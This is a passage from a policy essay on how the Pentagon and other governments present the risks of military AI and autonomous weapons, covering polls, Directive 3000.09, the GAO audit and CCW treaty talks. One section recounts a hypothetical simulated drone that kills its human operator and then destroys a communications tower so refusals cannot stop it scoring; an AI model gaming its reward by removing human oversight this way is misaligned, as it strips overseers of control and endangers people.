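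Before his time at the Pentagon, Michael Horowitz tested how hearing reasons for having autonomous weapons affects public support for them. The political scientist Charli Carpenter had found widespread opposition in principle. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), an article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Horowitz accepted her finding but reported that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) gives figures from a 2015 American experiment that appears to be his. Support was 61% for weapons that protected US soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41% for weapons that were meant for attack and worked no better. *Beyond Killer Robots* cites the same work among studies showing that people who feel threatened are more willing to support new military technology.

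Later experiments suggest that opposition depends heavily on whether people expect mistakes. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023) tested three worries about autonomous weapons on a large sample of Americans: that they cause accidents, that nobody is responsible when they do, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. Attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people thought these weapons were compared with human-operated ones. Rosendorf and colleagues found that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries they studied, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

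Much of the opposition to military AI depends on the errors people expect it to make. This matters for the claim about defence interests because a ministry knows the error rates and the public mostly doesn't. A reassuring statement about accuracy could therefore change minds, and so could a leaked test report that contradicts it. Such a statement would have little effect if opposition were purely moral.

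### Polls taken during the dispute with Anthropic

In late February 2026 the Pentagon demanded wider access to Anthropic's AI models, but the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute gave pollsters a reason to ask about military AI, and several did so within a month.

Americans agreed most about human control. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted on 25 February for a technology think tank, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. In a Fox News poll in late March, 93% of voters favoured leaving the final decision to a human, though the only alternative offered was to let AI systems alone have the final say. Fox also found that 54% of voters who had served in the military were uncomfortable with autonomous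 weapons.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51% of respondents opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Republicans supported it by 56% to 27%, while Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. Respondents were not told whether a person would approve the targets, so they may have pictured anything from a list on an analyst's screen to a drone that chooses its own targets.

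Most respondents to a Morning Consult survey did not want to abandon AI-controlled weapons. Only 21% wanted to develop and deploy them, but another 49% wanted to research them without deploying them, and 13% opposed even research. Almost equal shares were very concerned about AI weapons that fire without human involvement (54%) and about other nations using military AI against the United States (53%). Fear of a rival and fear of the weapons themselves evidently coexist, and research without deployment is a sensible compromise for someone who has both.

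Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that 47% of voters sided with Anthropic in the dispute and 31% with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Voters from military families also favoured Anthropic, by 44% to 35%. But the answers depended on the options offered. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), a poll for an advocacy group, asked what the government should do if a company refuses such uses. In that poll, 41% chose negotiating limits and 12% chose forcing the company to comply.

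These polls can't show that the dispute changed anyone's mind, because none of them includes answers to the same question from before the dispute. The dispute may not have reached many people. On 25 February, 56% of Morning Consult's respondents had heard little or nothing about it.

Younger Americans may have changed their views over a longer period. In an earlier poll, Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, 41% of those under 35 supported autonomous weapons, compared with 28% of those aged 50 to 64. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, the youngest adults opposed AI target selection by 69% to 24%, while the oldest supported it by 47% to 32%. The questions differ, so some of this reversal may not be real. If it is, it should worry the Pentagon, because the military recruits its soldiers from the younger group and its suppliers recruit many of their engineers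 from it.

### The alarm a ministry has reason to fear

A defence ministry has the most to lose from alarm about its own weapons, especially the fear that they will kill the wrong people or kill without a human decision. General worry about AI seems much less damaging, unless it also destroys people's belief that AI is useful. In the Reagan Institute survey, support for more military AI rose from 27% to 38% after respondents heard that experts thought it could give the United States a strategic advantage. A ministry that wants public support would therefore probably do better to advertise the benefits of AI than to argue that the risks are imaginary.

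A defence ministry seeking public support would also do well to promise that a person will always make the decision to attack. Nearly everyone wants this, and people are fairly tolerant of other uses of military AI. The promise is easy to keep for a decision-support system, where someone has to approve each target anyway. A ministry that wants weapons able to attack after losing contact with their operators cannot honestly make this promise, so it has the strongest motive to be vague about what "human control" means.

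## How has the Pentagon described the risks of its own AI?

Robert Work's 2016 promise that there would "always be a man in the loop" went further than his own department's written policy. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer who sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a valley has exercised some judgment, even if nobody looks at the tanks. Whether that level of judgment is appropriate is unclear because the phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

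### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Most of the directive is about procedure. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts. Before troops can use the weapon, the vice chairman and the policy under secretary must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

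In the first review, the officials check that the weapon will stop an attack, or get instructions from its operator, if it can't stay within the time and area the commander intended. They also check that the design accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target. In the second, they check how the weapon performed in realistic tests, including against an enemy who tries to fool it, and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't behave as intended. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

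Many weapons don't need this review. The examples below are invented, but the answers follow from the directive's definitions.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homing missile fired at a tank that the operator picked | No | Semi-autonomous: a person chose the target |
| Drone that attacks any tank of a given model | Yes | The operator chose a type of target, not particular tanks |
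| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | No | Supervised defence against equipment |
| The same gun, set to fire at people in approaching boats | Yes | The exemption doesn't cover human targets |
| Software that recommends buildings to bomb | Probably not | The directive excludes systems that are not weapons |

The last row matters because decision-support systems now perform many of the tasks that people worry about. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the whole "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system. The directive would then cover decision-support software, but only if the Pentagon changed its definitions.

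The directive also lets any of the reviewing officials ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration.

The directive neither forbids autonomous weapons nor describes them as safe. Its glossary lists ways they can fail, including coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and expressly not as "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The Pentagon had therefore publicly accepted some risk three years before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made accepting risk a slogan.

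### An answer to "killer robots"

In public, officials have mostly presented the directive as proof of restraint. When the Department of Defense announced the revision in 2023, it stressed human judgment, the law of war and proven reliability under realistic conditions. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. Breaking Defense described the longer text as helpful to weapons developers, because it gave them a flow chart and a working group to consult without imposing any major new limits.

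Before that revision, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told FedScoop that the 2012 version was "in many ways the world's first policy statement on autonomous weapon systems". He thought it had established a strong commitment to human judgment. In the same article, *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, he confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full review.

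For about a decade, the Pentagon pointed to a safeguard that it had never used. There are at least two innocent explanations. The armed services may not have wanted any weapon that needed the review, or they may have been reluctant to propose one because three very senior officials would have to review it. Less innocently, developers may have described their weapons as semi-autonomous to avoid the review. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

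Under the directive, the Pentagon's public affairs chief helps to develop guidance on how to handle public questions about autonomous weapons and approves its release. The content of this guidance would be much better evidence of a campaign to manage alarm than its existence, since any large ministry prepares answers to awkward questions.

### The Army adds a paragraph

The Army used the directive to respond to bad press about its Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS). In February 2019, it published a notice inviting companies and universities to discuss the project. It wanted armoured vehicles to "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than crews could by hand. "Engage" is the military word for attack, and Quartz ran a headline about killing machines.

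Within days, the Army added a paragraph to the notice to say that Directive 3000.09 still applied to the project and that "nothing in this notice should be understood to represent a change in DoD policy". In the same paragraph, the Army promised to check every use of AI against the Pentagon's legal and ethical standards.

The press coverage very likely caused the change, given the timing and the fact that nobody had tested anything new that week. The change fits the prediction that reassurance follows publicity, but the Army would also have made it if it sincerely thought reporters had misread a badly written notice. Army engineers insisted that a human gunner would still decide whether to shoot, and the notice gave no clear reason to doubt them beyond that one verb.

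The Army's original wording was already public, and the addition drew more attention to it, so the Army did not hide anything. The notice was for potential contractors, so the Army may have worried about losing engineers at least as much as about frightening voters.

The new paragraph did not promise that ATLAS would never fire by itself, because it cited Directive 3000.09, which permits such weapons if the right officials approve. The directive doesn't even require the senior review for a system that leaves each choice of target to the gunner. The Army could have written "a human gunner will make every decision to fire", which is shorter and more reassuring. Perhaps it wanted to keep the option of letting ATLAS fire by itself, or perhaps a lawyer just cited the most readily available official document.

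### Principles, tenets and trust

A year later, on 21 February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. The directive now includes them:

- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: staff understand how the AI works and can audit its data and design.
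- Reliable: each system has defined uses, and the Pentagon tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can switch off a system that shows "unintended behavior".

The last principle is an admission of sorts. An off switch for unintended behaviour is only useful if the behaviour can happen.

In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense turned the principles into six Responsible AI tenets, which cover governance, soldiers' trust, the design and purchase of AI products, requirements, the wider AI ecosystem, and the workforce. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

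*Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, explains the purpose of Responsible AI. According to the 2022 plan, Responsible AI builds trust, overcomes "uncertainty and hesitancy", and so speeds up adoption. The office in charge was meant to accelerate AI through rigorous testing and monitoring, while also removing regulatory barriers.

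The Pentagon's official, published policy was to reassure people about its AI, especially its own troops, who would have to rely on the software in combat. Telling soldiers that a system works is a legitimate way to earn their trust, provided the system has been properly tested first.

### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The drone earned points for finding and destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike. In Hamilton's account, the drone killed the operator because refusals kept it from scoring. When the trainers took away points for killing the operator, it instead destroyed the communications tower to block the refusals.

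The society published a summary, and news outlets around the world reported the simulation as a real event. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run it. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. But he didn't withdraw the warning. He said, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" to see that the outcome was plausible.

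His superiors may have pressured him to issue the correction, but it was probably true. Nobody has produced evidence that the test took place, and the original story is technically odd. For a drone to learn to attack its operator and the radio tower, the simulation must include an operator it can kill and a tower it can bomb, and must treat silence from the operator as permission to fire. A programmer would have to build all of that in, and would have little reason to do so except to demonstrate the problem.

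Researchers take the underlying problem seriously. A system trained to maximise a score may find ways of scoring that its designers never intended. People can accept that this happens elsewhere and still disagree about how likely it is in a real drone.

The episode is mostly evidence against the idea that the Pentagon tightly controls its message to manage public alarm. The officer in charge of testing voluntarily raised the danger in front of an audience, and repeated it while correcting himself. The Air Force did act quickly to stop an alarming story, but the story was false as told. It would be much stronger evidence of message control if the Air Force had denied a test that later turned out to have happened.

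### "Imperfect alignment"

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent a new AI strategy to senior leaders at the Pentagon, which by then also called itself the Department of War. The memo tells them to work on the basis that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment is AI researchers' term for how far a system does what people intend, and Hamilton's imaginary drone is an example of a badly aligned one.

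Hegseth said almost the same thing outside the Pentagon, in a speech at SpaceX the same month, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He told the audience that the alignment of the Pentagon's AI was imperfect and that he intended to go ahead anyway, so defence interests do not always play down the dangers of their AI.

The 2023 directive also accepted some risk, but it has officials decide what level of unintended attacks is acceptable for each weapon after reviewing its design and tests. Hegseth's memo settles the trade-off between delay and harm in advance, for everything from office chatbots to drone swarms, without estimating either risk. That may still be right for many of these systems, since a slow rollout of a tool that summarises documents loses time and prevents little harm. It is much harder to defend as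 a general rule for weapons, where one failure can kill people.

Several orders in the memo turn the preference for speed into procedure:

- New commercial AI models should reach the troops within 30 days of their public release.
- Officials must measure how fast the main projects deploy AI and how much people use it. None of the measures explicitly counts errors or accidents.
- Leaders must eliminate "blockers", a list that includes testing and certification along with hiring and contracting.
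- They must treat trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war".
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, and the memo neither mentions it nor makes an exception for it. Even so, a board of officials might hesitate to override a policy on weapons that kill. The law on notifying Congress covers waivers issued through the deputy secretary under the directive. If the board set the review aside on its own authority, the Pentagon might argue that it had no duty to report this. No public evidence shows that the board has tried to set aside the review.

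The memo also redefines "Responsible AI", under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'" and asks for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The "any lawful use" clause, which writes this into contracts, comes from the same passage. The 2021 tenets covered oversight, testing and monitoring by the Pentagon. The new passage mentions none of these and deals instead with what suppliers may not restrict.

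Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo, but he didn't formally repeal the older principles, so it is uncertain what they now require. This is arguably worse for public understanding than a repeal, because an official can still truthfully say that the Pentagon is committed to Responsible AI, and a listener who remembers the 2021 version will misunderstand.

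### The directive comes up for revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. AI has changed a great deal since 2023, so regular revision can be reasonable. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, is among those who think the definitions need an update. But the order came in a presidential memorandum that was meant to speed up the use of AI and that also reversed several oversight requirements from the previous administration, as DefenseScoop reported.

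Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rushed update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgment. His letter shows that people who don't want to ban American weapons can also be alarmed by them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the annual defence bill would write the directive's review into law, so that a board that can waive only non-statutory rules could not waive it. The draft would also require records of how weapons select their targets and a central file of failures and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association, though, the committee also urges the Pentagon in the draft to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee would rely on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions,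 but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

Meanwhile the weapons programme has grown. Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare at the end of September, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### What the auditors found

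The GAO review is one of the few accounts of whether and how the Pentagon applied the tenets in practice. The auditors asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included software that recognises targets and tools for surveillance and tactical decisions.

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Had the team identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Were any of the project's requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none were |
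| Would someone monitor the system's output continuously after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |

The answers come from NPR and from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In the first row, having found risks means that a team has been looking for them, as it should under the tenets. The four teams that had found none may be more worrying, unless their projects were harmless or at an early stage, as some of the ten were.

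The third row shows that three officials didn't know whether monitoring would happen. This is harder to excuse, because monitoring is how the Pentagon would learn that a system had started to behave in an unintended way, and the fifth ethical principle depends on it.

The auditors warned that ten cases can't show how common these problems are. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the real total was higher. The ten cases weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects (the 95% interval).

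The findings about the Responsible AI office don't have this problem, because they describe the office itself. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for it in 2023. Three were filled by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the Pentagon didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the Pentagon said collaboration could have helped them with problems they had during that time. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

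Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained to NPR why the tenets had so little force: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". The Pentagon had signalled that its staff should follow the tenets but had never made them a formal instruction.

The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, eight days after publication. That delay means little by itself, but the Pentagon also didn't answer when NPR asked for a date.

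### Public relations or a policy reversed?

One could read this history as a long public relations exercise, in which the Pentagon produced principles and flow charts because they sounded good, never meant them to constrain its actions, and dropped the pretence in 2026 when its leaders no longer saw a need for it. The unfilled posts, the vague word "appropriate" and a review procedure that nobody had used in ten years all fit this reading.

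On the other reading, the people who wrote the rules meant them, and new leaders with different priorities reversed them. The directive's level of detail supports this reading. It requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly, which a purely cosmetic document wouldn't need to include because few people outside the Pentagon would ever check. This reading also fits the recollection that many officials believed autonomous weapons were already prohibited.

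Hegseth's complaint about "blockers" is some evidence that testing and certification were actually being done, since they were slowing somebody down. But most of his list is ordinary bureaucracy, such as computer approvals and slow hiring, and it isn't evidence either way on whether the Responsible AI tenets had any effect.

The dates are evidence against the simplest version of either account. The GAO carried out its survey between June and August 2025, months before the January memo, so the memo can't have caused the gaps the survey found. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, under the administration that had written the tenets and revised the directive. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks. This explanation is plausible but unfortunate, since other work on AI safety apparently kept the council from meeting.

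The commitments were probably sincere, but the Pentagon never provided enough staff or authority to uphold them through a busy year, let alone under a hostile secretary. Public relations explains the Army's extra paragraph in 2019 better than it explains the directive. Sincerity matters less to someone who relied on the assurances, because a sincere promise with three people to carry it out offers little more protection than an insincere one.

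None of these documents shows the Pentagon telling the public that a particular system was safe while its own staff recorded that it wasn't. Testing for that would require the risk assessments of the six teams in the GAO survey and the Pentagon's public statements about their projects. Since January 2026, Pentagon leaders have had less need to deny that their AI is risky, because they openly argue that delay is riskier. They can make that argument without disclosing which risks they have accepted.

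## How do governments describe autonomous weapons in treaty talks?

Hegseth's argument that delay is riskier than imperfect AI was meant for Americans. It would persuade few governments at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where most want limits on them. American diplomats have argued there that autonomy in weapons can spare civilians. Because treaty talks could turn alarm about these weapons into law, governments that want them presumably have their strongest reason to play down the danger there.

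The CCW is a framework treaty with five protocols, each on a type of weapon or its remains. One of them banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had made much use of them, and campaigners want a sixth for autonomous weapons. But the 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement, as the Associated Press points out. A government can therefore block a new protocol without convincing anybody that its weapons are safe.

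Governments that lost patience with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons negotiated the bans on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside it, and they could do the same for autonomous weapons. A state that blocks talks there therefore benefits from having a respectable reason, and delegations set out their reasons in working papers.

### The argument that autonomy saves civilians

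In March 2018 the United States submitted a working paper called *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It listed five ways to reduce civilian casualties:

- munitions that destroy or disable themselves
- software that makes commanders more aware of civilians
- better forecasts of what an attack will do
- automatic selection and attack of targets
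- machines that reduce the need for soldiers to shoot immediately in self-defence

The American delegation concluded that states should encourage this innovation rather than "stigmatize or ban" it.

Only the fourth item describes an autonomous weapon. A shell that disables itself after missing its target may well save a farmer's life, but the campaign against killer robots isn't about such shells. The fourth item also depends on what "precise" means. A precise weapon hits what it aims at, even if its software has mistaken a school bus for a troop carrier. Judging whether the software would spare civilians requires knowing its error rate among decoys, smoke and crowds, which armed forces seldom publish.

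The word "stigmatize" is more relevant to the claim about defence interests. Arms control is more likely when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, and here a government was asking others not to make a technology seem horrible. But it was addressing diplomats in a working paper, which few voters would read. Israel made a similar case in the 2018 talks, urging the group to consider the humanitarian advantages of autonomous weapons, such as better precision.

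Russia began with a different argument. In a working paper of November 2017, it called the lack of working examples of autonomous weapons the main problem in the discussion. The Russian ambassador who complained about "science fiction" that same month was repeating this written position, so he probably hadn't just picked up a wrong number from the campaigners, though his government may have.

By November 2025 Russia's reason had changed. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made transcript, records the Russian delegate telling the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was "unacceptable to exaggerate the risks and threats of AI use" and that AI in weapons could reduce errors. He was speaking about a resolution on military AI in general, and he also objected to its provisions for including academics, companies and campaign groups in the discussion.

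Over eight years, Russia went from saying that autonomous weapons didn't exist to saying that military AI makes fewer mistakes, and it opposed new rules both times. Russia may have decided to oppose the rules first and found reasons afterwards. But the weapons had come into existence in the meantime, so an honest government would also have needed a new argument.

### Definitions that leave little to ban

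Britain's old definition of "autonomous", used in a 2011 Ministry of Defence note on drones, covered only systems that understood their commanders' intent. The ministry called anything that just followed rules, however complicated, "automated". The definition was reassuring, but it is unlikely that anyone designed it to escape a treaty, because the note came three years before the CCW took up the subject.

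In *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?* (2018), a House of Lords committee objected that the UK government's definition of autonomous weapons differed from those of other governments and would make an international agreement harder to reach. The committee asked for a new definition within eight months. The government replied that it had no plans to change the existing one.

A second Lords committee found in *Proceed with Caution* (2023) that Britain by then had no working definition of autonomous weapons, and asked the government to adopt one. The government declined, partly because a narrow definition could soon be out of date. That is a fair worry, but without a definition Parliament cannot check a promise not to have such weapons.

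In an April 2018 working paper, China proposed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is deadly, acts without human control during its entire task, can't be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The table applies the two definitions, and the CCW's 2025 working draft, to four imaginary weapons.

| Weapon | Britain's old definition | China, 2018 | CCW draft, 2025 |
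| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile that homes in on a tank the operator chose | No | No | No |
| Drone that chooses its own tank, and that the operator can recall | No | No | Yes |
| The same drone, with no way to recall it | No | No | Yes |
| Machine that learns, can't be stopped and attacks anything it meets | Only if it understands orders | Yes | Probably |

Neither Britain's definition nor China's covered the weapons that companies were building. Britain's required a machine about as intelligent as an officer, and China's required one that couldn't tell a soldier from a child. The drone in the third row falls outside China's definition because it attacks only tanks and doesn't learn.

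Chinese diplomats said in the same month that they would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. The ban would have restricted China very little under the diplomats' own criteria for such weapons, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks and hardly any army wants a weapon that it can't switch off. Still, diplomats often begin with the worst cases because those are the easiest to agree on. China later divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" groups, using much the same criteria for the first. Several governments that do want new law also favour dividing them into two groups.

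Governments can also stretch the meaning of "human control". In another 2018 working paper, Britain described control as something people exercise throughout a weapon's life, from design and testing to the planning of an attack. This description is sensible up to a point, since people make most of the important decisions about a missile before they launch it. But it also allows a ministry to say that humans control a weapon even if nobody is monitoring it when it selects a target.

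### How the votes moved

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. It decides by majority, so no state can veto its resolutions, but they aren't binding on states.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstained | US vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| 2024 | Talks in New York open to all states | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
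| 2025 | That the CCW finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations" | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* lists the number of votes in favour for the first two years, and Human Rights Watch (2024) gives the full 2024 result. The 2025 figures are from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives what appears to be the committee-stage count for autumn 2026.

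In 2025 the United States and Israel joined Russia, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea in voting no. Israel and China had both abstained at the committee stage in 2023, and China abstained again in 2025. Britain voted in favour. India switched from no in 2023 to yes in 2025. India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right place to balance military necessity against humanitarian needs.

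Before the American no vote, the 2025 text had added a mention of future negotiations, and the United States had a new president. The change of president probably mattered a good deal, because American diplomats also opposed the separate resolution on military AI. In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, they promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", which they said would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. They openly defended American freedom of action and did not claim that military AI is harmless.

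The diplomats offered some reassurance by calling the United States the "gold standard" for military AI and citing the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles. Two months later, Hegseth issued the memo that put speed ahead of alignment and redefined "Responsible AI". The diplomats may not have known the memo was coming, but anyone abroad who relied on their assurance had reason to feel misled.

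A government's vote against a resolution is not a reliable sign of what it thinks about risk. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States publicly committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But in 2025 all three voted against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI.

### November 2026 in Geneva

The CCW's expert group finished its draft on autonomous weapons in September 2026. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours cutting the text in a closed session. They removed requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users take ethics into account, and that people verify AI-identified targets before a strike. The *Post* relied on documents and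 three sources familiar with the talks, and neither government answered its questions.

The Seventh Review Conference, where the member states could decide to start treaty negotiations, opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

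*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the best account of the last night, though some of it is corridor talk and its publisher, Lex International, wants a treaty. A clear majority backed the seven states' proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, other delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all its operative parts. The majority then gave up one phrase after another to keep Russia and the United States on board. The "protocol" became "an instrument", which might or might not be binding. At around two on Saturday morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

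States agreed that the expert group will develop an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, but they put off deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

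The delegations spent that night arguing about legal force. By these accounts, nobody tried to calm anyone's fears, and the veto made doing so unnecessary. This does not fit well with the idea that defence interests first try to reassure people when a treaty threatens them.

### The people who warn

In August 2026 the United Nations and the Red Cross appealed for urgent rules on autonomous weapons. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (Irish Times, 2026) quotes the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". The campaign Stop Killer Robots told the disarmament committee in 2025 that "the clock is ticking and time is running out".

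Campaign groups need attention and donations, and alarm attracts both. They also depend on funders who share their aims. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* describes Lex International as a philanthropic group that funds work in this area. Some campaigners' statements go further than the evidence. After the November conference, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that "these weapons enable atrocities". The Associated Press report that quotes him describes the activists' own view in more modest terms: drones that strike independently have been used in a few instances but not widely deployed.

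The seven states also have interests. Brazil has a sizeable arms industry, but none of the seven is a leading developer of autonomous weapons, so a ban would mostly restrain stronger countries. Pakistan, which told the conference that its decision would make or break the convention's credibility, borders a larger and richer rival. Among the countries that abstained in 2025, Türkiye makes armed drones and Poland borders Russia. Interests seem to predict positions fairly well on both sides, which is a reason to examine the arguments themselves.

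### Do the objectors believe their own arguments?

Officials may sincerely think that precise weapons spare civilians and that existing law is enough. Their legal argument is serious, because the law of war already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would harm them excessively, whatever the weapon. According to Jurist, most governments reply that these laws were not designed for automated targeting. For example, before an attack, a commander has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. If a drone chooses its target two hours after launch, the commander has to do this without knowing what the target will be or who will be near it.

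The wording a government accepts gives some indication of what it believes. A government that defends autonomous weapons as accurate should be happy to require that they be reliable. The deletions reported in September therefore count against the humanitarian argument, especially since the Pentagon's own directive requires realistic testing. One possible innocent explanation is that lawyers strike a vague word from an international text because foreign governments would help interpret it, but keep the same word at home, where they interpret it themselves. This explains the deletion of "ethical considerations" better than that of "reliable", because engineers can measure reliability.

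Similarly, a government that considers existing law sufficient should have no objection to a text that restates it. The United States has acted more consistently with that position than Russia. Løvold describes drafts in which the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, and he attributes this narrowing to both countries, so American diplomats were apparently willing to discuss a restatement. Russia reportedly refused to mention "prohibitions and restrictions" even in a text that might never bind it, although existing law consists of prohibitions and restrictions and both words are in the convention's full name. Russia's conduct looks more like a wish to keep its options open than satisfaction with existing law.

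Delegates could have believed their claims about precision and still had orders to prevent a treaty. Their instructions from home, which governments rarely publish, would show whether those governments privately considered the danger greater than they stated in their working papers. The drafting in 2027 will provide an easier test if another delegation proposes the word "reliable" again and the United States has to decide whether to strike it out.

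## What do armed forces disclose when AI is linked to civilian deaths?

When a strike kills civilians, an army has to answer questions about a particular target on a particular day, whereas diplomats can debate the reliability of autonomous weapons in general terms. Outsiders can sometimes check the army's answers. The best-known cases linked to AI involve decision-support systems.

### A school in Minab

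The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran, after teachers had phoned parents to collect their children. The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Both boys and girls attended, though many reports call it a girls' school. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children.

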